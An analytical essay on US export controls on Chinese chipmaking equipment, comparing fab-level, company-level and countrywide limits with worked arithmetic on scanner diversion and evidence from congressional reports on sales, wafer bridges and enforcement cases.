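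## Does each principle favour fab-level or countrywide limits?

Officials who want a maximal lead have more reason to restrict a tool throughout China than officials who want a relative one, because under a maximal lead a machine that reaches the wrong fab remains a concern indefinitely. "Small yard, high fence" can support either fab-level or countrywide limits, depending on why someone wants a small yard.

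### How long a leaked machine matters

Suppose a Chinese company buys an immersion scanner for a 28 nm fab and then moves it to a fab that makes 7 nm chips. Under a relative lead, this does harm only until the limit reaches 7 nm, when any Chinese company could buy the same scanner openly. In late 2022 the leaders were at 3 nm, so a two-generation rule would already have allowed China 7 nm chips (3, 5, 7), and moving the scanner would not have reduced the intended lead. A three-generation rule would have set the limit at 10 nm, so the scanner would have arrived one generation early. If the leaders take three years to reach each new node, the move would have done harm for three years.

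Under a maximal lead, the limit never moves to 7 nm, so if the scanner works for fifteen years, it is used throughout that time to make chips that Washington wanted to prevent.

Officials pursuing a relative lead can therefore accept some leaks, and fab-level limits may be good enough for tools behind the frontier. The newest machines are an exception, because a leaked EUV machine could take China past several limits at once. That is a reason to withhold EUV machines from the whole country whether the aim is a relative or a maximal lead. The Dutch had been doing so for three years when Sullivan gave his speech.

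A relative lead also makes a countrywide ban less harmful, since a maker of car chips would have to wait only a few years for its scanner. The principle therefore makes the choice between fab-level and countrywide limits less important, but does little to settle it.

Kevin Wolf, who helped run export controls at the Commerce Department under Obama and now practises law, wrote in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024) that the Biden administration had come to see China's ability to make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment as a "per se" threat to national security. On that view, it doesn't matter which Chinese company runs an advanced fab, and officials have to worry about any machine that could end up in one.

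A maximal lead doesn't always require countrywide limits on immersion scanners, though. An extra scanner for a 7 nm fab shrinks the US lead in output but not in chip generations, and Sullivan did not say which lead he meant. Officials who care about generations should focus on the tools China would need for 5 nm. The case for banning immersion scanners throughout China depends mostly on output, which matters for AI because developers need very large numbers of chips.

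### Why keep the yard small?

Fab-level limits keep the yard small by restricting few buyers, while a countrywide ban on a few tools does so by restricting few items. The original arguments for a small yard give some help in choosing between them, but some favour fab-level limits and others favour countrywide ones.

Gates wanted a short list because the government could monitor only a limited amount. A countrywide ban needs little monitoring because officials check a machine's type and destination once, before it leaves the exporting country. Under a fab-level limit, they have to keep track of what a Chinese fab makes for as long as the machine is there. Gates's argument therefore supports banning a few tools countrywide.

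If BIS is short of expert staff, it will also struggle more to enforce fab-level limits than a list of banned machines. At a House hearing in November 2025, lawmakers worried about staff losses at the bureau, and Wolf urged them to find it more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience, according to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China's chipmaking* (2025).

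Laskai and Sacks wanted a small yard for another reason, to protect the revenue and technical ties that American companies had in China. That reason favours fab-level limits, which let most sales continue.

The "high fence" principle gives some support to countrywide limits, because buyers can evade a fab-level limit by moving a machine to another fab, however strict the licensing policy is. But a government could also make fab-level limits harder to evade with better inspections, if China allowed them.

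### A hundred scanners

Suppose Chinese companies want to buy 100 immersion scanners, 30 for advanced fabs and 70 for mature ones. The numbers in this example are invented, but the total is realistic, since McGuire says China bought 90 from ASML in 2024. A fab-level limit would block the 30, but if buyers diverted 20% of the other 70, 14 scanners would still reach advanced work. A countrywide ban would stop those 14, but it would also stop 56 that would have stayed in mature fabs, or four civilian sales for each diverted scanner.

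More generally, if buyers divert a share d of the scanners they order for mature fabs, the price of stopping each diverted one is

(1 − d)/d

The number of scanners that mature fabs want cancels out, so only the diverted share matters.

| Diverted share (d) | Civilian sales lost for each diverted scanner stopped |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |
| 40% | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1 |

At a diverted share of 20%, extending the ban to the whole country is worthwhile only if a diverted scanner does more than four times as much damage as a lost civilian sale. How much damage a diverted scanner does depends on the policy's aim. Together, the 14 scanners do 42 scanner-years of unwanted work if each matters for three years, as in the three-generation case, and 210 if each matters for fifteen.

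The diverted share depends on how badly the advanced fabs need scanners and how easily they can get them through someone else. Suppose the companies that own the advanced fabs order their 30 scanners in the name of mature fabs, and nobody notices. Added to the 70 genuine orders from mature fabs, these bring the total to 100 and the diverted share to 30%. The fab-level limit then blocks nothing, while a countrywide ban would block about 2.3 civilian sales for each diverted scanner it stops.

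Inspections could in principle measure the diverted share. If inspectors chose 30 scanners at random and found them all still making mature chips, the share would probably be below 10%, since at 10% the chance of 30 clean results is only about 4% (0.9^30). Thirty visits a year is not many, but American officials can't choose scanners at random in China. In February 2026 a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration for countrywide controls partly for this reason. Their letter argued that restrictions on particular companies are hard to verify once equipment is in China, according to IBS Electronics' *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China* (2026). SemiWiki reports that inspectors need Chinese authorities' approval for visits, and GAO found much the same in 2002 and 2008.

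An inspector could also find every scanner in the right place and still miss evasion of the limits. Suri (2026), in *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, describes "wafer bridges", which get around limits on particular fabs and tools by splitting the production of advanced chips between several facilities. The wafers move between facilities, so the machines don't have to.

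### What the example leaves out

The arithmetic ignores smuggling, Chinese substitutes and sales by allies, and each of them can raise the price of a countrywide ban.

If smugglers still brought in 4 of the 14 scanners, the ban would stop only 10, and 5.6 civilian sales would be lost for each scanner stopped. Smuggling is probably a smaller problem for scanners than for AI chips, which smugglers can pack into ordinary server racks. A scanner is enormous and needs regular servicing by its maker, and McGuire doubts that China could keep its DUV machines running without ASML's engineers.

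Chinese substitutes matter more. If a Chinese toolmaker can supply a comparable machine, a ban doesn't stop anyone from getting one. The 56 civilian orders go to the Chinese company, which can spend the money on improving its product, and the 14 diverters can buy from that company too.

Sales by allies matter most for tools that both American and foreign companies make. Suppose Washington alone bans an etching tool that a Japanese company also sells, again with 56 civilian orders and 14 diverted ones, and the Japanese company fills half of each group. The ban stops 7 diverted tools, and American companies lose 56 civilian sales, or eight for each diverted tool stopped. A purely American ban on immersion scanners would make little sense, because only Dutch and Japanese companies sell them. CNAS (2026) argues more generally that restrictions work only if all the supplier countries act together,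 and that none of them wants to give up the Chinese market first.

The example also assumes that a scanner does no harm in a mature fab, which some supporters of countrywide limits dispute.

### The case for countrywide limits

McGuire's main argument is about enforcement. He told Congress that countrywide controls are relatively easy to implement and leave far fewer opportunities for diversion than controls on particular companies. He also thinks officials should accept very little risk of failure. In the scanner example, he thinks a diversion does so much damage that it would be reasonable to give up four civilian sales, or perhaps even nineteen, to prevent it.

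He endorsed two proposals, both of which the House Select Committee on the CCP had made the month before. They differ greatly in size.

The narrower proposal would ban the node-agnostic tools that BIS has already identified as chokepoints, including every DUV lithography machine. This fits the "small yard" principle of controlling few items, and it covers the machines for which fab-level limits are least effective.

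The broader proposal would ban any tool that can process 300 mm wafers. Advanced fabs use only that size, so the ban would cover every tool useful to them. But most fabs making chips at 90 nm or below also use 300 mm wafers, so it would cover most modern chipmaking equipment. The yard would not be small, whether measured by items, buyers or trade. The trade-off for each tool would probably also be worse, because the ban would include many machines that advanced fabs have little need to obtain by diversion, including types that Chinese companies can already make. The major toolmakers, which get roughly 40% of their revenue from China, would also stand to lose much more.

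McGuire supports the broader ban partly because he wants to slow China's production of mature chips. China made 34% of them in 2023, and he cites a projection of 47% for 2027. Anyone who shares this goal would count many of the 56 lost civilian sales as a benefit and would want the ban even if nobody diverted any equipment, so the price formula is irrelevant to them.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the White House's AI Action Plan, testified alongside McGuire. In *Export Control Loopholes* (Ball, 2025), he focused on immersion scanners such as the NXT:1980i, which the Dutch let ASML sell to certain Chinese companies for mature production. Ball said that companies in China stockpile these scanners or divert them to more advanced lines, and that China depends on them for all the AI chips it makes.

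The point about dependence is strong, because it means each scanner China doesn't get limits its output. The claim about diversion is too sweeping. Taken literally, it means that no scanners stay in the mature fabs that ordered them, in which case a countrywide ban would prevent no civilian sales. McGuire's own evidence contradicts this. He says China is using foreign tools to take over the market for mature chips, which it could hardly do if the machines were all in storage or in 7 nm fabs. Neither witness estimated what share of the scanners buyers divert.

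Fab-level limits don't solve the separate problem of stockpiling. A company can buy scanners for a mature fab it really intends to build, keep them in a warehouse, and decide later what to do with them. The stored machines become less sensitive over time under a relative lead, but under a maximal lead they stay just as sensitive, and the seller can't take them back.

If Ball is even partly right about diversion, his argument leads to a countrywide ban on immersion scanners, though he did not explicitly propose one. He wanted Washington to seek its allies' agreement first, and to use the foreign direct product rule if they did not agree soon. He also left it to Congress to decide whether China should be allowed a foothold in mature chips, though he compared the danger of such a foothold to China's use of rare earths as leverage.

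### The case for targeted limits

The best argument for targeted limits is that broad controls would shrink the lead they are meant to maximise. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents most of the American chip industry, made this argument to BIS in its comments on the October 2023 equipment rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on Semiconductor Manufacturing IFR* (2024) argues that if Washington restricts only cutting-edge tools, a Chinese toolmaker that wants to replace them faces a huge investment and a small market. It usually stays in "follower" mode, making cheap tools for the less demanding part of its home market. It may try to make more advanced tools, but the frontier keeps moving. If Washington restricts older tools as well, the Chinese toolmaker has a much larger market to itself, which justifies much more investment. The sales,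 experience and money it gains there can help it develop better tools.

In the example, a ban would make the 56 civilian buyers customers for a Chinese scanner. On this argument, that is the main reason not to ban the sales, and ASML's lost revenue is secondary.

The argument is convincing for tools that Chinese companies can nearly make. The association reported that local companies won almost half of the equipment tenders from Chinese foundries in the first eight months of 2023. Their share of the whole market that year was only 14%, so they were presumably winning smaller orders. The argument is less convincing for immersion scanners, because a larger market helps a company only if it has a product to sell. If the Chinese government is willing to pay for a domestic scanner anyway, as Sullivan's "nearly limitless resources" implies, extra customers may not speed up the work much.

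Supporters of countrywide limits answer the rest of the argument by proposing to ban only what China can't make. The February 2026 letter called for countrywide controls on "all equipment and subcomponents that China cannot produce indigenously", according to India Weekly, and the sponsors of the MATCH Act describe their bill in similar terms. Under this test, American companies could keep selling older tools and taking customers from Chinese toolmakers. Officials would also have a reason to release a tool once China could make it, which the aim of a maximal lead doesn't give them. But the ban itself could still lead China to develop the missing tools sooner.

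Charles Wessner of CSIS, speaking to CIO Dive in 2026, also wanted a targeted effort "to slow, not to block" China. He was concerned about research spending: "When you cut revenue by 20%, you cut R&D by 20%." That assumes companies always spend the same share of revenue on research, which is roughly right but not always true. His argument applies to any control that costs companies a lot of revenue, whether it is fab-level or countrywide. A countrywide ban on a few scanners could cost less revenue than a fab-level control on every American product, if the restricted fabs were large customers.

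The Semiconductor Industry Association also criticised the existing fab-level limits. It complained that American companies were losing sales because other governments had no equivalent of Washington's rules on end uses and buyers. It said that some customers whom the rules didn't affect were avoiding American parts for fear of future restrictions. It also wanted BIS to treat competitors alike, so that a licence for one company's product would lead quickly to licences for comparable products from its rivals.

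Even minor requests from the association show how fab-level limits interfere with ordinary business. It asked BIS to confirm that moving an approved item elsewhere in China for repair or storage did not need new permission. The request is reasonable for an honest company, but a company that had diverted a machine could also claim it was in storage.

### Wolf's view

Wolf's main concern is whether a control is "plurilateral", meaning that the other countries that make the product impose it too. He is wary of broad controls, but that does not make him a supporter of fab-level limits over countrywide ones.

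In his 2024 testimony, he expected the shared American, Dutch and Japanese controls on specific types of equipment to be "quite effective" at delaying China's advanced chips. The purely American controls on end uses, buyers and servicing target particular fabs and companies. He thought these would work for a while but were "quickly becoming ineffective" because no other country had adopted them.

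Wolf proposed that allies also adopt controls on end uses and buyers. That would often require new laws, because their systems were largely built to license listed items connected with weapons. Countrywide controls therefore have a practical advantage, since an allied government can add a scanner to an existing list more easily than it can create an American-style rule about what happens inside Chinese fabs.

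But it may be harder to persuade allies that they should. At conferences abroad, Wolf found that most people thought an export control should cover only items with a direct link to a weapon. Someone would ask what 128-layer NAND had to do with a nuclear bomb. People who think that way will more readily accept refusing a scanner to a fab that supplies the Chinese military than to one that makes chips for cars.

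Wolf also warned that a control whose only purpose is to help American industry will eventually hurt it, because no ally will join in. This is a serious problem for defending a countrywide ban as a way to stop China from dominating mature chips. Ball's version of the argument, that China could use its dominance to disrupt other economies, has a better chance of winning allied support because it gives allies their own reason to join.

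Wolf accepted unilateral controls in some cases, including when the United States has a unique advantage in a technology and national security requires controlling it. He agreed that the foreign direct product rule was working, but expected foreign companies to eventually remove American technology from their products. McGuire thinks they would find that nearly impossible. If McGuire is right, Washington could impose countrywide limits on ASML indefinitely. If Wolf is right, it could do so for some years, but would then have less influence over ASML than before.

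*Experts tell House panel export-control gaps let China build chipmaking capacity* (2025), an AI-written summary from Citizen Portal, reports that Wolf told lawmakers at the November 2025 hearing to define loopholes precisely and look for effective measures that don't unduly harm American companies. He said the government should control an item if national security requires it, and otherwise leave it alone. That principle would allow a countrywide ban on a tool that is dangerous to sell, but not a ban whose main purpose is commercial.

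### Company-level limits as a middle course

The main argument for company-level limits is that some Chinese companies are much more likely than others to divert a scanner. Suppose that of the 70 orders for mature fabs, 40 come from companies that have never made advanced chips and 30 from companies that also run advanced fabs. If the first group diverts 5% of its scanners and the second diverts 40%, that makes 2 and 12 diverted scanners, the same total of 14 as before.

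| Restriction added to the fab-level limit | Diverted scanners stopped | Civilian sales lost | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all sales to companies that run advanced fabs | 12 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Then refuse everyone else too | 2 more | 38 more | 19 |

On these numbers, a company-level limit gets most of the benefit of a countrywide ban for about a third of the cost. A countrywide ban would make sense only to someone who thinks a single diverted scanner is extremely damaging.

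Companies can evade this limit by changing their names and owners. McGuire lists Huawei-affiliated fabs that are not on the Entity List, although they are often across the street from fabs that are. He thinks another unlisted company, GTX, exists only to get around the restrictions on its parent. If half of the 12 diverted orders moved to companies like these, the limit would stop 6 scanners instead of 12, and the amount given up for each scanner stopped would double to 3.

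Some listed subsidiaries also face lighter licensing policies than their parents. McGuire wants to close these gaps by listing every affiliate, but he doesn't think that would be enough, because China builds fabs and sets up companies faster than BIS can list them. He therefore also wants countrywide limits. Wolf declined to give a general verdict on the Entity List, saying one would have to go through it almost company by company.

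A countrywide licence requirement is another compromise. Wolf points out that governments always require licences for more exports than they intend to refuse, so that officials can review a sale beforehand using information the seller doesn't have. The Dutch, who already license the NXT:1980i case by case, can change their minds about a buyer without waiting for it to appear on a list. The MATCH Act leaves allies some room for this, since the version in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would accept licensing policies with "the same practical effect" as countrywide controls. But licensing helps only if officials can tell which buyers are likely to divert tools, and checking after a sale is as hard as it would be under a fab-level limit.

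### The facts that would decide it

The choice depends mostly on what share of the equipment is diverted to advanced chipmaking, and whether a few companies account for most of the diversion. If honest makers of mature chips divert almost nothing and officials can identify the others, company-level limits or careful licensing would do nearly as well as a countrywide ban. If orders move freely between companies, or mature fabs do part of the work on advanced chips, officials won't be able to keep any list of buyers up to date, and the case for a countrywide ban is much stronger.

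Officials also need to judge how soon China could make a substitute for each tool. They could reasonably choose countrywide limits for a scanner that China won't be able to make for ten years, and fab-level limits for an etching tool that a Chinese company will sell next year. They would also need to know whether the Dutch and Japanese would enforce a ban and, if they didn't want to, how long Washington could make them.

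## What happened when controls were aimed at particular fabs?

Nobody outside China can directly measure how much equipment the buyers divert, so the next best evidence is what the toolmakers sold and to whom. The House Select Committee on the CCP spent eleven months collecting this information for its October 2025 report. All five big toolmakers gave it figures for their fiscal years 2022 to 2024 and part of 2025. The committee assumed the figures were accurate, did not look for illegal sales, and did not accuse any company of making them.

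In 2024, buyers in China spent $38 billion on the five companies' machines and services, 66% more than in 2022. That was 39% of the companies' worldwide revenue. According to TrendForce, a market research firm, China's share ranged from 36% at ASML and Applied Materials to 44% at Tokyo Electron.

### What the sales totals show

The $38 billion covers fabs throughout China, including many that make only mature chips and presumably the Samsung and SK Hynix plants that Washington allowed to keep buying, so it doesn't measure evasion. Timing also partly explains the growth since 2022. Some toolmakers told the committee that when customers elsewhere cut their spending in 2023, the toolmakers filled the gap by shipping Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022. Buyers had placed some of those orders before the October 2022 rules.

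The committee's figures for "restricted" companies are more useful. It counted a company as restricted if it was on the Entity List, on a Treasury list that limits American investment, or on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies. It also counted known affiliates of those companies. Of the three lists, only the Entity List creates an export licence requirement, so a sale to a restricted company could be legal without a licence. The table combines the committee's figures with McGuire's totals for each seller's China business.

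| Seller | Sales to China, 2024 | Sales to companies already restricted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials, Lam and KLA | Over $20 billion | $0.79 billion | About 4% |
| ASML | Over $11.5 billion | $2.98 billion | About 26% |
| Tokyo Electron | Over $5.5 billion | $1.23 billion | About 21% |

These sales to restricted companies total about $5 billion, or 13% of the $38 billion. The other 87% went to buyers that the US had not restricted at the time.

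### Companies that Washington listed late

Five restricted companies were among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers: SMIC's Beijing company, the memory maker YMTC, and three newer chipmakers called SwaySure, Pengxinxu (PST) and SiEn. BIS did not list the three newer ones until December 2024, after four of the toolmakers had finished their fiscal year, so the overlap is less serious than it sounds.

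These three are still the best-documented case of new firms buying what listed firms could not. Chinese company records show that SwaySure and PST belong to an investment company owned by the Shenzhen city government. The investment company also owns PXW, a chipmaker that BIS listed in 2022, and the toolmaker SiCarrier. The evidence of common ownership is strong, but the evidence that Huawei directs them is more circumstantial. In October 2024 the committee's leaders asked the Commerce Department to act against fabs they believed were secretly working for Huawei, but wrote only that the network "appears to include" the three firms (Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi, 2024, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo Urging Action Against Huawei's Clandestine Chip Network*). BIS listed all three about seven weeks later.

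The affiliates rule would not have solved this problem, because SwaySure and PST are PXW's sister companies rather than its subsidiaries.

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued for tighter controls in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. They estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and that more than half of all the equipment would come from American companies. If they are right, the network's spending was about a fifth of the five toolmakers' China sales.

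Lam's figures show how quickly buyers can change. The share of its China revenue from companies that were restricted at the time fell from 29% in 2023 to 7% in 2024. But companies restricted by February 2025 provided 59% of its 2024 China revenue. So about half of that year's China revenue, some $3.3 billion, came from companies that Washington had not yet restricted but soon would.

The House Select Committee on the CCP suggested that Lam may have moved its sales to substitutes that were "stepping in to fill the same role" as its old customers. That is probably true of some of the new customers. But Patel and colleagues quote Lam's finance chief, Douglas Bettinger, telling investors that the company's big Chinese NAND customer "went away in '23". He said the growth since then was "a different mix entirely", with almost no Chinese NAND. A fab that makes other kinds of chip is a poor substitute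 for a NAND maker. Some of the growth may have come from the DRAM maker CXMT, which counts as restricted because the Defense Department added it to its own list in January 2025, though BIS had not added it to the Entity List.

### The wafer bridge

The earliest public account of the wafer bridge seems to be from Patel and colleagues, published on 28 October 2024. They wrote that a bridge connects two SMIC buildings and that an automated overhead track can move wafers between them. One building was on the Entity List and made advanced logic chips. The other could import tools because it was supposed to run only mature processes. SMIC could therefore send a wafer there for a step that needed a tool the advanced building couldn't buy, and bring it back.

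Members of Congress soon raised the issue. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement* (2024) identified the advanced side as SMIC South and complained that BIS could refuse SMIC South an item and then license the same item for the building at the other end of the bridge. In December, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Urges Raimondo to Close Dangerous Loopholes in New Export Control Rules* cited "a recent report" of the bridge and warned that SMIC "could easily use" it to transfer technology. By April 2026, Suri was describing wafer bridges as one of China's established workarounds.

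These accounts may all go back to one piece of research, so they shouldn't count as four independent confirmations. The claim that the bridge exists is quite credible, since SMIC could hardly hide it. But Patel and colleagues only inferred that SMIC uses it to break the rules, asking readers whether they really believed that nothing was shared. Their suspicion is reasonable, but a company might also connect two buildings simply to balance the work between them.

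BIS responded on 2 December 2024 with guidance requiring sellers to treat a fab that is physically connected to an advanced one as part of the same facility, unless BIS issues an advisory opinion that resolves the concern, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). For American sellers, this largely removes the advantage of putting the mature line in a separate building with a bridge. Bloomberg's *GOP China Panel Chair Slams US Chip Curbs for Huawei Loopholes* (2024) reported that Moolenaar objected that BIS was still applying different restrictions to different parts of SMIC.

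The guidance also doesn't help with neighbours that have no physical connection. Patel and colleagues found from satellite images that Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up, was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW. McGuire also points to new SMIC sites in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin, which the company describes as 28 nm. He says evidence suggests that they are working well below 28 nm, but he doesn't present that evidence. In most of these cases, the public evidence shows that diversion would be easy but doesn't show that it happened.

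### American tools that reached SMIC

The best-proven breach was by an American toolmaker, Applied Materials. In February 2026 BIS (2026) announced that the company and its South Korean subsidiary would pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, for illegal exports to China. They had made 56 unlawful shipments to SMIC, worth about $126 million, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026).

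Applied Materials shipped ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. It sent them to South Korea for assembly in 2021 and 2022, and then on to China without the required licences, TrendForce reported, citing Reuters. The company knew that SMIC was restricted, since it applied for over 100 licences to supply SMIC and its subsidiaries between 2020 and 2022, according to the BIS order. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without taking action.

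Buyers have also been accused of using intermediaries. *SMIC in the Crosshairs*, from the technology blog techovedas, reports that in September 2025 BIS listed two Chinese firms, GMC Semiconductor Technology and Jicun Semiconductor Technology, for allegedly obtaining American tools for restricted SMIC units. BIS can list a company without a trial, so the listing is weaker evidence than the Applied settlement.

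Until December 2024, American toolmakers could also legally supply restricted fabs from factories abroad. Lam could not ship a certain advanced etching chamber from the United States to an advanced Chinese fab. But Patel and colleagues wrote that it could sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia, even to a company on the Entity List, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. BIS closed this route by extending the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment. McGuire thinks the change worked, because American toolmakers slowed their sales to restricted fabs over the next three months. However, the passage he cites from the Select Committee mainly discusses ASML and Tokyo Electron, whose home countries BIS had exempted from the rule.

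### Allied machines and engineers

The House Select Committee on the CCP found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's combined sales to already restricted companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2024. American toolmakers' sales to such companies fell by 56%, which implies a drop from about $1.8 billion to $0.79 billion. A footnote in the committee's report instead gives a 16% increase for these American sales. The committee probably mixed up two definitions of a restricted company in the footnote, because the 56% fall matches its other figures.

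The tripling overstates how much backfilling took place. Washington kept adding companies to its lists, so sales to a Chinese firm that bought the same amount from ASML every year would start to count once Washington restricted it. And most of ASML's sales are lithography machines, which no American company makes, so they can't have replaced American ones.

Tokyo Electron, the American toolmakers' main rival, sold restricted companies $1.23 billion of equipment in 2024, about 3% of the five toolmakers' China sales. Some of those machines probably replaced American ones, and McGuire says allied firms backfilled at several advanced fabs. But the committee did not match Tokyo Electron's sales to orders that American companies had lost.

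The fall in American sales is stronger evidence. If the restrictions had no effect, American sales to restricted companies should have grown as the lists did. Instead they fell by more than half, so the restrictions clearly constrained the sellers they covered.

Servicing is harder to measure. McGuire says that allied companies keep engineers on site at advanced fabs, including SMIC and Huawei facilities, and that this has helped SMIC South expand and waste fewer chips. He gives no source for the engineers' presence, though he worked on these controls in government. The committee found that ASML had applied in 2023 and 2024 for American licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China, and that BIS had approved none of the applications when the committee looked. But ASML can service most machines without American permission, so the applications don't show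 how much work it did. TrendForce's *U.S. Seeks to Extend Chip Equipment Controls to Maintenance* (2026) shows that Washington was still trying to bring such servicing under its controls in July 2026.

### Where the limits did bite

American engineers left advanced Chinese fabs after the October 2022 restriction on US persons, which McGuire says led every American company to stop maintaining equipment there, both on site and remotely. The fabs also lost other help from toolmakers, which Allen (2025), in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, says had included planning factories, installing machines and solving production problems. Industry sources told him that some toolmakers had even done contract research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. Toolmakers can still legally help mature fabs, and Allen sees reason to suspect that some Chinese firms have deceived American suppliers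 to get advice for advanced work.

**YMTC** probably suffered most. Lam's account of losing a NAND customer fits the timing of the restrictions on YMTC, and Allen says the controls reversed China's progress in NAND, though perhaps not permanently. In 2019, before any significant American controls applied to it, YMTC had begun a campaign to replace American equipment, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on it full time.

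The controls on **SMIC** have had mixed results. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity for advanced logic has grown only a little since BIS listed SMIC in 2020, with most of the growth at SMIC. But the listings of Huawei and SMIC were meant to stop them getting beyond 10 nm, according to CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, and SMIC reached 7 nm anyway. BIS also kept approving many of the licences that SMIC's suppliers requested. Between January 2021 and September 2024, a different toolmaker from the one that filed 196 applications requested 66 licences to supply SMIC or its affiliates. BIS approved 39 and denied 5. If SMIC is now stuck at 7 nm, the main reason is probably the countrywide block on EUV machines, and the fab-level limits have probably done more to slow its expansion.

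Patel and colleagues say that **CXMT**'s 18 nm DRAM process was covered by the October 2022 threshold, but a year later BIS specified a new way to calculate half-pitch, which put the same process just outside. CXMT also started calling the process 19 nm. BIS changed the DRAM threshold again in December 2024, so CXMT's escape from the control may have been temporary.

The toolmakers absorbed these losses quite easily at first. Applied's chief executive, Gary Dickerson, estimated in 2024 that the rules had closed more than 10% of the Chinese market to the company, but said it had grown faster than the equipment market as a whole.

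The boom began to fade in 2025. Mark Dougherty, who heads Tokyo Electron's American business, said the industry's China sales had started to decline, partly because of new regulations, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. China provided 24% of ASML's revenue in the first quarter, down from 36% in 2024. ASML and Tokyo Electron also sold less to restricted companies in early 2025 than in 2024, though still more than in 2022. The December 2024 listings may have contributed to the decline, as may the end of the backlog and of Chinese stockpiling.

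### What a countrywide rule would have changed

Chinese orders for ASML's immersion scanners come closest to a test of how fab-level limits compare with countrywide ones. The Dutch restricted three newer models countrywide in late 2023, and the House Select Committee on the CCP found that Chinese orders for two of them, the 2050i and 2100i, then fell to zero. Orders for the older NXT:1980i, which was still under a fab-level limit, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

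| ASML sales, by number of machines | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's share of immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| China's share of dry lithography machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |

By McGuire's count, China bought 90 immersion scanners in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. The countrywide limit therefore stopped sales of the models it covered, but buyers switched to the nearest model they could still get, the 1980i. The increase shows that a countrywide limit also needs to cover close substitutes, although it doesn't show that the extra 1980i scanners went to advanced fabs.

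A countrywide rule would have blocked shipments of controlled tools to SwaySure, PST and SiEn before they were listed, and to the building at the far end of SMIC's bridge. It would also have applied to CXMT regardless of its half-pitch. But it would have covered only the listed types of tool. Applied's ion implanters were outside the categories that BIS controls countrywide, and shipping them to SMIC was already illegal.

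ASML and Tokyo Electron were able to sell $4.2 billion of equipment to restricted companies in 2024 because the Netherlands and Japan had not adopted Washington's restrictions on particular buyers. An American countrywide rule would not have stopped those sales, or stopped allied engineers from servicing SMIC South. If the two governments had adopted Washington's restrictions, limits on particular fabs and companies could have stopped many of the sales without a countrywide ban.

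Late listing seems to have been the bigger gap in dollar terms. ASML and Tokyo Electron sold another $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024 to companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025, and Lam sold about $3.3 billion. Some of these sales were to companies such as CXMT that toolmakers could still legally supply, and the figures don't measure how much of the equipment was used to make advanced chips.

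A countrywide rule on the 1980i was hard to separate from agreement among allies, because Washington could keep the scanner out of China only by persuading the Dutch government or overriding it.

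## Has the lead grown since 2022, and what has it cost?

The lead over China has grown since 2022 in the most advanced logic chips and in AI chips, but it has shrunk in memory. It is unclear whether the lead in chipmaking equipment has grown or shrunk. China has made progress in all four areas.

### Logic chips

SMIC makes China's most advanced logic chips on a process it calls N+3. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Huawei phone chip made on this process, the Kirin 9030, in SemiAnalysis's laboratory. They compared it with a cheap phone chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process. The SMIC chip had 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, and the TSMC chip had 107.7 million. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* also classes N+3 as an improved 7 nm process, well short of the 5 nm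 processes that TSMC and Samsung sell.

TSMC has moved on to 2 nm, which provided 8% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (杨, 2026, *台积电 2026 年第三季度净利润 7630.6 亿元新台币，同比增长 68.7%*). In late 2022, SMIC was at 7 nm and the leaders were at 3 nm. Counting 7, 5, 3 and 2 nm as successive nodes, the lead has grown from two nodes to three.

The lead has also grown when measured in years. TSMC began mass production at 7 nm in 2018, and SemiAnalysis reported in mid-2022 that SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips, so SMIC was then about four years behind. TSMC reached 5 nm in 2020, and SMIC still hasn't, so it is now six to eight years behind.

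SMIC's N+3 process compares better on density than on power use. Without EUV machines, SMIC has to form its finest wires by quadruple patterning, which raises costs and the chance of errors. Those wires are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in Intel's newest laptop processors, but STEEL Team and colleagues found that N+3 as a whole is 38% less dense than the densest version of Intel's process. On power use, one of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer arithmetic than Huawei's fastest core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, which makes it more than five times as efficient. Huawei's designs account for some of that difference, and SMIC's manufacturing for the rest.

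Huawei is trying to make up for this by stacking chips. Its Kirin 9050 Pro, which went on sale in autumn 2026, has two layers of the same size, one for computing and one for fast memory, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). An online analyst who studied photographs of the chip thinks SMIC makes the computing layer on N+3 and the memory layer on the older N+2. Huawei says the design cuts the main processor cores' power use by 41% at equal performance and raises density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre. Huawei counts transistors differently from STEEL Team. The research firm Bernstein estimates that Huawei is now about three years behind Apple in phone chips, down from four a year earlier.

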